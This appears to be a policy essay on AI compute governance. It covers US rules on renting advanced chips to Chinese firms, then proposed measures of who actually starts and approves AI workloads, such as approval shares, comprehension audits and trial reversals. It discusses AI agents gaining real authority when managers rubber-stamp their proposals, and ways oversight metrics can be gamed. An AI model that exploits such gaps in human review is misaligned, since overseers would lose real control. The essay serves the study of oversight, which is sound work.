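Renting has let Chinese companies use chips that American law kept them from buying. Telepolis.pl's *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, describes how INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, got access to about 2,300 advanced Nvidia chips by renting servers in Indonesia. The Indonesian operator bought the chips only after it found its Chinese customer. A count of chips by owner would list these under an Indonesian company, and shipping records would show that they reached their declared destination, so neither would identify the Chinese user.

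American export law mainly regulates shipments. The main statute, passed in 2018, covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026) explains that a data center in Southeast Asia could generally rent chips to a Chinese company without a licence because the chips did not move. Cloud companies had operated on this understanding for nearly twenty years, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*.

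The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, changed this on 19 November 2026 with a rule that it said would stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). A seller now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data center outside the United States that provides a large amount of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers data centers that provide this much compute to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries.

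The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that a customer exceeds the limit with 758 of them. INF Tech's chips came in 32 racks with a TPP of about 2.6 million each, for a total of 83 million, almost seven times the limit.

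The new limit applies to much smaller users than the laws on training do. At 34% utilisation, 758 H100s would need about 15 months to reach even Europe's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. INF Tech's 2,300 newer chips could reach it in a little over two months.

The rule also requires data centers to check whether companies from the listed countries own or control their customers, and requires chip sellers to obtain evidence of those checks. If a data center refuses, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a forbidden use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. The rule still applies after the sale. For example, if a data center in Malaysia starts renting its chips to a Chinese company a year after installing them, its owner or operator may need a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centers that were already renting out more than the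 limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

These records show who the customer is, who owns it and how many chips it can use, but seldom what it does with them, except in two cases where the rule depends on the purpose of the work. A data center can avoid the licence requirement if a customer uses the chips only for a commercial recommender system and someone files a notice with BIS. The rule also covers remote access used to train or supply models for companies from the listed countries, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A data center that does not read its customers' data will rely partly on what they tell it about their purpose.

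The rule still has gaps. It adds up chips only across "linked" data centers, meaning those that share work over a network, so a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centers without exceeding the limit at any of them. It could hardly use all 7,000 for one large training run, but it could use them for experiments or inference. The rule also leaves out data centers inside the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported.

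Nvidia will not sell to buyers that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. A data center that rented 4,000 of its 10,000 H100s to a Chinese company would be within Nvidia's limit but far above the BIS limit.

BIS also claims that many earlier rentals were already illegal. A rule from October 2023 banned exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, and BIS now says this includes chips whose computing power a Chinese company rents. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), says the agency's claims about past deployments are contestable. BIS's claim seems strongest for a deal like INF Tech's, in which the operator bought the chips with that customer in mind. It is harder to defend when a data center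 bought chips for general use and later rented some to a Chinese company.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit authority over the renting of computing power. The Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) describes the bill's purpose as controlling remote access to items under the 2018 statute. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November.

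The supporters' case for the bill is hard to reconcile with BIS's current position. A statement from Senator McCormick's office (2025) argued that people could train models on American chips remotely and that BIS had "no authority to require a license". The new rule partly avoids this problem by regulating chips according to who will rent them, rather than regulating the rental itself. The bill would make that approach unnecessary. It would apply when a foreign person uses a controlled item over a network from a different location, so BIS could also restrict rentals from data centers inside the United States.

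If the bill passed, BIS would still have to decide which chips, customers and uses to cover, and whether providers must identify their customers, before any new records were created. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports the bill but argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

Congress may act through another bill first. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that in early December congressional leaders agreed that the annual defence bill would include the AI Overwatch Act, which also restricts remote access by Chinese AI companies. Congress had not yet passed the package. Eastland says the ban on selling the most advanced chips to China would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban that also covers remote access.

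The same package includes the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips sent abroad to have a way to track their location or check the owner's inventory. Nvidia has already announced that it will require some cloud customers outside the United States to use its tracking software. Tracking could expose smuggling, which makes estimates of chip ownership in China uncertain. But INF Tech's chips would have passed any location check, because they were in Indonesia, where their owner had installed them.

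## Comparing the cases and measuring who decides

The table sets out who makes each decision in seven cases. Entries marked "probably" are inferences, because the companies have not said.

| Case | Owner of the chips | Who allocates capacity | Who starts workloads | Who approves them | Who can stop them | Records that outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Mostly Microsoft | A few senior executives | Customers, employees, Copilot users and agents | Executives and customers, mostly through contracts and budgets | Microsoft or the customer | Executives' remarks to investors |
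| Google's AI research | Google | Senior executives, then managers at DeepMind | Researchers, probably with agents | Managers at several levels | Managers and researchers | Interviews with former employees |
| Colossus 1 | SpaceX | Anthropic | Claude's users and their agents, and Anthropic's staff | Anthropic's executives, probably through budgets | Anthropic at once; SpaceX by ending the lease | Price, length and notice period |
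| Borg | Google | People who set quotas | Employees and programs | People who set quotas | The user, or Borg by evicting a task | Eight clusters in May 2019, with a "user" who may be a group |
| OpenAI's research | Mostly cloud companies | OpenAI's executives and team leaders | Researchers and AI agents | Executives for the largest runs, standing budgets for most others | Staff, and in some cases software | Statistics that OpenAI chose to publish |
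| INCITE | US government | A committee of managers, with the Department of Energy's consent | Research teams and their software | The same committee, after outside review | The team or the facility | Leader, institution and hours for each project |
| INF Tech's rented chips | An Indonesian operator | Probably INF Tech | Unknown | Unknown | INF Tech or the operator | Press reports |

In every case with good evidence, a small group makes the largest decisions. Musk could probably end the Colossus lease alone, a few executives divide the chips at Microsoft and Google, and one committee chooses the INCITE projects. Far more people can start a workload than can move capacity from one use to another.

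The cases differ most in how fast someone can change what the chips are used for. OpenAI moved GPUs between models within a week, while SpaceX has to give Anthropic 90 days' notice and INCITE makes its awards once a year. If a customer's contract covers a GPU's whole useful life, Microsoft cannot reassign that GPU.

AI systems also take part at different steps. At OpenAI they start experiments, and at Google one wrote part of the rule for picking machines. None of the cases contains good evidence that AI sets budgets or decides whose work comes first.

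Only INCITE publishes who received how much computing time, and even its lists do not show whether a person or a program started the jobs. Epoch AI's count of chips by owner covers far more hardware but has less detail about each owner. For example, Epoch calls it "quite unclear" whether the hyperscalers use most of their compute for cloud customers, their own AI labs or their own products.

### Four measures

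A company that logs its workloads could calculate who starts and approves them. Let *c*ᵢ be the compute that workload *i* uses, for example in hours of H100 time, and let *C* be the total for all workloads over a month or a year. Then:

- Human-initiated share = (sum of *c*ᵢ over workloads that people started) / *C*
- Individually approved share = (sum of *c*ᵢ over workloads that a person approved separately) / *C*
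- Budget-approved share = (sum of *c*ᵢ over workloads that had no separate approval but ran within a budget that a person had approved) / *C*

No workload counts towards both approval shares, so their sum is the fraction of compute that someone approved in some form.

Compute outside the human-initiated share includes jobs started by fixed programs, as on Borg, as well as jobs started by AI. A nightly backup that an engineer scheduled, for example, is not evidence that AI is in charge. A useful log would therefore have separate labels for jobs started by people, fixed programs and AI systems.

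Full human approval can still mean that only five people approve everything. The effective number of approvers shows how widely approval is spread. If person *j* approved a fraction *s*ⱼ of all the approved compute, the effective number is

1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + *s*₃² + …)

Economists use the same sum of squares to measure market concentration. If five people each approve 20% of the compute, the result is 1 / (5 × 0.04) = 5. If one person approves 80% and four others approve 5% each, the result is about 1.5. The formula also works for initiators, and the result can differ greatly from the one for approvers. For example, one committee approved all the INCITE time on Frontier in 2026, which went to 50 projects.

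*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest published proposals, suggesting 14 ways to track how far AI has taken over AI research. One is to measure how companies divide compute among activities such as pre-training, experiments and their own use of agents. Another is to survey how AI took part in high-stakes decisions, including launching training runs and dividing compute among teams. Chan and colleagues think companies could collect the compute figures fairly easily, because they already track compute closely to control costs.

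### An invented company with 1,000 units of compute

Suppose a company uses 1,000 units of compute in a month, all on chips that people own:

| Workloads | Units | Who started them | Recorded approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training run | 400 | People | Individual |
| 2,000 experiments | 350 | AI agents | Standing budget |
| Inference that people requested | 125 | People | None |
| Inference that agents requested | 125 | AI agents | None |

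People started the training run and half of the inference, so the human-initiated share is (400 + 125) / 1,000 = 52.5%. The individually approved share is 40%. Another 35% ran under the budget, which brings the total approved share to 75%. The human-owned share is 100%, and it would still be 100% if agents had started everything.

The results depend heavily on which workloads count. Suppose a regulator counts only workloads above 1 unit. If the experiments are all the same size, each uses 0.175 units, and an inference request uses far less, so only the training run counts. People started and approved it, so initiation and approval are both 100% human, and the figures omit 600 units of other work. Laws that apply only to very large training runs leave out smaller workloads in the same way.

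Counting workloads instead of compute distorts the result in the opposite direction, by understating people's share. Excluding inference, people started one of 2,001 workloads (0.05%), but that workload used 53% of the compute.

The figures also depend on how the company keeps its records. If executives had formally approved the inference capacity as a standing budget, total approval would rise from 75% to 100% without any change in what the chips did. If the company could not tell people's requests from agents' requests, human initiation could be anywhere from 40% to 65%, and the company should publish that range instead of guessing at the midpoint.

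The effective number of approvers depends on who signed. If one executive approved the training run and another approved the experiment budget, the effective number is 2.0. If 20 managers had instead each approved an equal part of the experiment budget, there would be 21 approvers, but the effective number would be only 3.4, because the executive who approved the training run would still account for more than half of the approved compute.

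Joint approval, as in OpenAI's proposed veto for three senior people, is harder to count. A company could credit each of them with a third of the compute, but the result would be the same as if each had approved a smaller run alone. So a company that publishes the effective number should also state how many people must agree to a large run.

### Approval without a decision

A signature is weak evidence that the person who signed made the decision. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. It notes, for example, that top executives often approve their divisions' projects automatically.

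In their model, a superior with formal authority and a subordinate both try to find out which of several projects is best. The superior succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. If the superior succeeds, she picks her own favourite. If she fails, she accepts the subordinate's recommendation, because picking blindly could turn out much worse. The subordinate therefore decides in effect when he succeeds and she fails, which happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

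With *E* = 0.1 and *e* = 0.9, this is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The superior makes a real choice 10% of the time, and in the remaining 9% of cases neither knows enough, so no project goes ahead. A log would list her as the approver of every project that went ahead. The calculation doesn't depend on the subordinate being human, so an AI agent that proposes experiments to a busy manager could have the same real authority.

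In Aghion and Tirole's model, signing proposals unread is sensible rather than lazy if the effort of reading them outweighs what the manager gains. Suppose the superior's favourite project is worth 100 to her and the subordinate's favourite is worth 100*α* on average, where *α* measures how well their aims match. Raising *E* by ten percentage points then gains her 10 × (1 − *αe*). If *α* is 0.8 and *e* is 0.9, the gain is 2.8. If both rise to 0.95, it falls to about 1. So as agents become more capable and more likely to propose what their managers want, managers have less reason to read the proposals.

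The same model shows why a company may want inattentive managers. Subordinates who expect their boss to overrule them have less reason to look for good projects. A manager with too many people to supervise cannot interfere much with any of them, so they have more reason to take the initiative. Urgent decisions also get less scrutiny, because waiting for more information leaves less time for a project to produce benefits.

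An uninformed superior still has some power if she can demand proof. Aghion and Tirole note in a footnote that if one of the possible projects would harm her, and the subordinate can prove that his is a different one, she can refuse to approve it until he does. The safety cases that OpenAI proposed for large training runs could work this way. Reviewers would have to understand the evidence well enough to judge whether it ruled out an unacceptable danger, but they would not have to know which run was best.

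Adding reviewers does not always help, because each may leave the work to the others. If one reviewer with a 10% chance of understanding a proposal is replaced by three with independent chances of 3%, the chance that anyone understands it falls to about 9%, even though the effective number of approvers rises from one to three. This problem is smaller when the reviewers want different things, because each then has a reason to check. OpenAI's plan has some of this advantage, since its head of safety and its head of research are responsible for different goals.

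Aghion and Tirole also describe an arrangement much like a standing budget. A subordinate can start work without permission, and the superior can evaluate it later and stop it, at a cost. She stops it only when she expects to lose more by letting it continue. If interrupting a run wastes $1 million, mistakes that cost less than that will usually go uncorrected, even if she notices them.

### What happens as the AI improves

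*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts this model to a company in which a person and an AI system both look for the best project. The AI finds it with probability *E*, and the person chooses how much effort to make. A more reliable AI reduces that effort even if the person has the final say, because the person can fall back on the AI's recommendation. If the person does not have the final say, effort falls further, and the person may "fall asleep at the wheel".

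Their simplest version makes it possible to calculate how much the person still decides. Suppose the person has the final say, and the AI's favourite project gives the person 80% of the benefit of the best alternative. The person then learns enough to choose with probability 1 − 0.8*E*, and the AI in effect decides whenever it has a recommendation and the person does not know enough:

| Probability that the AI finds the best project | The person decides | The AI in effect decides | Neither knows enough |
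|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 90% | 28% | 65% | 7% |

In both rows a person has the right to make every final decision, so a record of formal approval would show 100%. The numbers are not forecasts, because they depend on an assumption about how burdensome people find effort, which was chosen for convenience. The direction is more reliable, because it holds whenever people find effort burdensome and trust the AI more as it improves.

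In the model, if people and the company want the same thing and the AI has the final say, the company can be worse off with an AI that is right half the time than with no AI, because people stop looking into the question themselves. Athey and colleagues conclude that a company might deliberately use a less reliable AI to keep its employees alert. That seems unlikely among companies competing to build the best AI, but they could withhold the AI's recommendation until the reviewer has written down a first opinion.

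### Testing whether approvals are real

A refusal rate is easy to collect, because a log of approvals can also include refusals. A manager who has approved 3,000 requests in a row may not be reading them. But Aghion and Tirole warn that subordinates censor themselves when they know a proposal will fail, so a strict manager with well-informed staff may refuse very little. A company could also inflate the rate by having agents submit obviously bad proposals. Changes to proposals are worth recording too. INCITE granted about half of the hours teams requested, which is evidence of real choices that a count of accepted projects would miss.

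Review time is most informative when it is very short, because a manager cannot judge a 50-page proposal in 20 seconds without having already discussed the project for weeks. Long review times are less informative, because a document may stay open while nobody is reading it. An AI-written summary also shortens the review, but it lets the AI choose what the manager sees. Chan and colleagues suggest attaching a few questions to the approval of major decisions, including whether AI supplied the options or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change. The answers would depend on memory and honesty, and Chan and colleagues expect that some researchers would understate AI's role to protect their reputations.

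A trial reversal would test whether decisions can still be changed. A manager would pick a few at random, stop the work or give the chips to a rival proposal, and record how long this took and what was lost. In the invented company, stopping four of the 2,000 experiments would waste at most 0.7 units. The results would be directly relevant to the dispute between *Gradual Disempowerment* and its critic.

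Small trial reversals can be falsely reassuring. Stopping four experiments is easy, but stopping all 2,000 might halt research. Staff who know about the exercise may also cooperate more readily than they would in a real dispute. OpenAI's shutdown in July was a much larger, unplanned test. Anyone who runs a trial reversal should also track how the chips are used afterward, since researchers may use them for similar work, as probably happened at OpenAI in August.

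*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes testing directly whether the people responsible for a piece of research understand it. Independent auditors would choose the research and question those people, much as examiners question a doctoral student. The researchers could use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer the questions. They would have to explain the design, the code and the choices they made, but not why a model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can fully explain that. If they failed, the company would have to hold back any release that depended on the work until they had filled the gaps in their understanding.

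Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many audits it would take to find at least one failure:

| True failure rate | Audits for a 90% chance of finding a failure | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 9 | 17 |

Finding a failure is easier than measuring how common failures are. If one of 17 random audits failed, the true failure rate could plausibly be from under 1% to almost 30%. This range assumes that failures are independent, but one overworked team may account for many of them.

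These audits would have to change before they could test approvals of compute. As proposed, a team passes if its members collectively understand the work, even if the executive who approved the chips understood none of it. Auditors would also have to ask the executive what she knew when she approved them. In the invented company, the log records individual approval for 40% of all compute. If the approvers had understood the work behind 70% of that compute, 28% of the total would have had informed individual approval.

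There is some reason to expect poor results. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more and that his colleagues are losing the ability to take real ownership of research that models drive. One researcher's opinion is weak evidence about a whole company, but OpenAI's figures on how often people intervene are compatible with it. Bodkin and colleagues point out that someone can intervene when the output looks wrong without understanding the code behind it.

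### Split workloads and chains of agents

Any size threshold gives companies a reason to divide their work. The invented company could split its 400-unit training run into 500 stages of 0.8 units each, and a rule about workloads above 1 unit would then cover nothing. It might do this only because short stages are easier to restart after a fault. Grouping workloads by project would solve much of the problem, unless the company also split its projects.

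A better solution is to take a random sample instead of using a threshold. An auditor could pick 1,000 chip-hours at random and check who started the workload running in each. Large workloads would appear often because they use many chip-hours, and so would small workloads that together use many. In the invented company, people would have started the workloads in about 525 of the 1,000 chip-hours, and the estimate would usually be within about three percentage points of the true share.

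Tracing who started a workload is difficult when agents start other agents. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to improve a model's memory. The agent assigns parts of the task to five subagents, which launch 40 experiments. All 40 count as started by AI if the log records who launched each experiment, but as started by the researcher if it records who made the original request.

Both rules can mislead. If the rule names the launcher, human initiation falls whenever agents divide their work more finely, even if people give the same instructions as before. Naming whoever started the chain instead makes almost everything count as human, because a person turned on the first agent at some point. If every agent in the invented company traced back to a person's request, human initiation would be 100%, and the measure would be as uninformative as the human-owned share.

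A company could log whether each workload was started by a person or by another workload. Anyone with the log could then count the steps back to a person and see when that person last gave an instruction. A researcher who requests 40 particular experiments decides more about how compute is used than one who told an agent months earlier to keep improving the model. The company could report how much compute went to workloads that a person started directly, and how much was used more than a day after the last instruction from a person.

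This distinction may soon matter a great deal. Bodkin and colleagues cite a scale of AI adoption by Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code. At its fourth step, Claude starts most of the agents, while people set the aims and intervene only when something looks unusual. Cherny placed Anthropic on the third step and said it was pushing towards the fourth. A company at the fourth step might still trace every workload to a person, but that person's instruction could be many days old and several stages removed from the workload.

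### Gaming and secrecy

Once a company's reputation or legal position depends on these measures, the company has a reason to improve its numbers in the easiest way. It could require an employee to click a button before each of the 2,000 experiments, which would take less than three hours a month at five seconds a click. Human initiation would rise from 52.5% to 87.5%, even though agents would still choose every experiment. A company could also approve one very large budget each year, or add signatures from people who have no time to read what they sign.

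Some of these tricks would be easy to expose. If agents had their own accounts, they could not submit jobs under a researcher's name. If a company had to publish the size and duration of its standing budgets, outsiders could distinguish a thousand small budgets from one that covered everything. Clicks every five seconds would show up in the review times. It would be much harder to expose a manager who reads each proposal slowly and always follows the AI's recommendation, because she may have been right to agree with it every time.

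The companies would also collect most of the data about themselves. Chan and colleagues worry that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention. Some may instead overstate it, since automated research is likely to impress investors and recruits. Outside organisations could check the data or collect it to a common standard, which would also make companies easier to compare. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to give independent evaluators internal access, but it is unclear whether this will include records of compute.

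Chan and colleagues propose that companies list what their AI systems may do and how much human approval each action needs. Such a list would be useful even without a log. It would show, for instance, whether an agent may start a training run without asking and, ideally, how large that run may be. It would reveal much less about a company's plans than a record of its experiments would. But practice can differ from the written rules, especially if exceptions are easy to get or approval is perfunctory.

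Chan and colleagues rate both the distribution of compute and the use of AI in major decisions as highly sensitive. They recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, with perhaps only industry-wide totals made public. Totals protect secrets but hide differences between companies. If five companies of equal size have an average human-initiated share of 60%, all five may be at 60%, or four may be at 70% and one at 20%. Publishing the lowest figure alongside the average, without naming the company, would reveal that one company is far below the average. A regulator could then ask that company for an explanation.

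### The case for still counting owners

Outsiders such as Epoch AI can estimate who owns AI chips without the owners' help, but nobody can estimate from outside who starts the workloads. Ownership estimates already cover most of the world's AI chips, while for the next few years, records of who decides how chips are used will probably cover only the few companies that choose or are legally required to keep them. A rough estimate for all companies can be more useful than a precise one for only the most cooperative.

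Ownership also gives people powers that a log of workloads does not record. Even a perfect log of Colossus 1 would not show that SpaceX can end the lease. Aghion and Tirole follow Grossman and Hart in treating ownership as one source of formal authority, which matters most when the person who has it is well informed and wants something different. Such moments may be rare, but they may also be the most important, for example when an owner decides whether a dangerous system keeps running.

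Counting owners also helps measure the unequal ownership of capital that worries the critic of *Gradual Disempowerment*. If chips became a major source of people's income, an initiation log would not show whether that income went to a hundred people or a billion.

Counting owners can also show that a label is misleading. Epoch AI finds that companies appear to own most of the projects Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", although the name suggests that states control the chips. Nvidia uses the term for projects that governments outside the United States support to advance national interests, and these made up around 15% of its AI sales in 2025. The governments may still have influence through subsidies, contracts or law, but finding out how much would require other evidence.

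These arguments support counting the chips' owners and measuring how unequal their holdings are, but not measuring the share that humans own, which is always 100%. An owner count is most useful when reported alongside the terms of the main leases, which determine how soon each owner can take its chips back.
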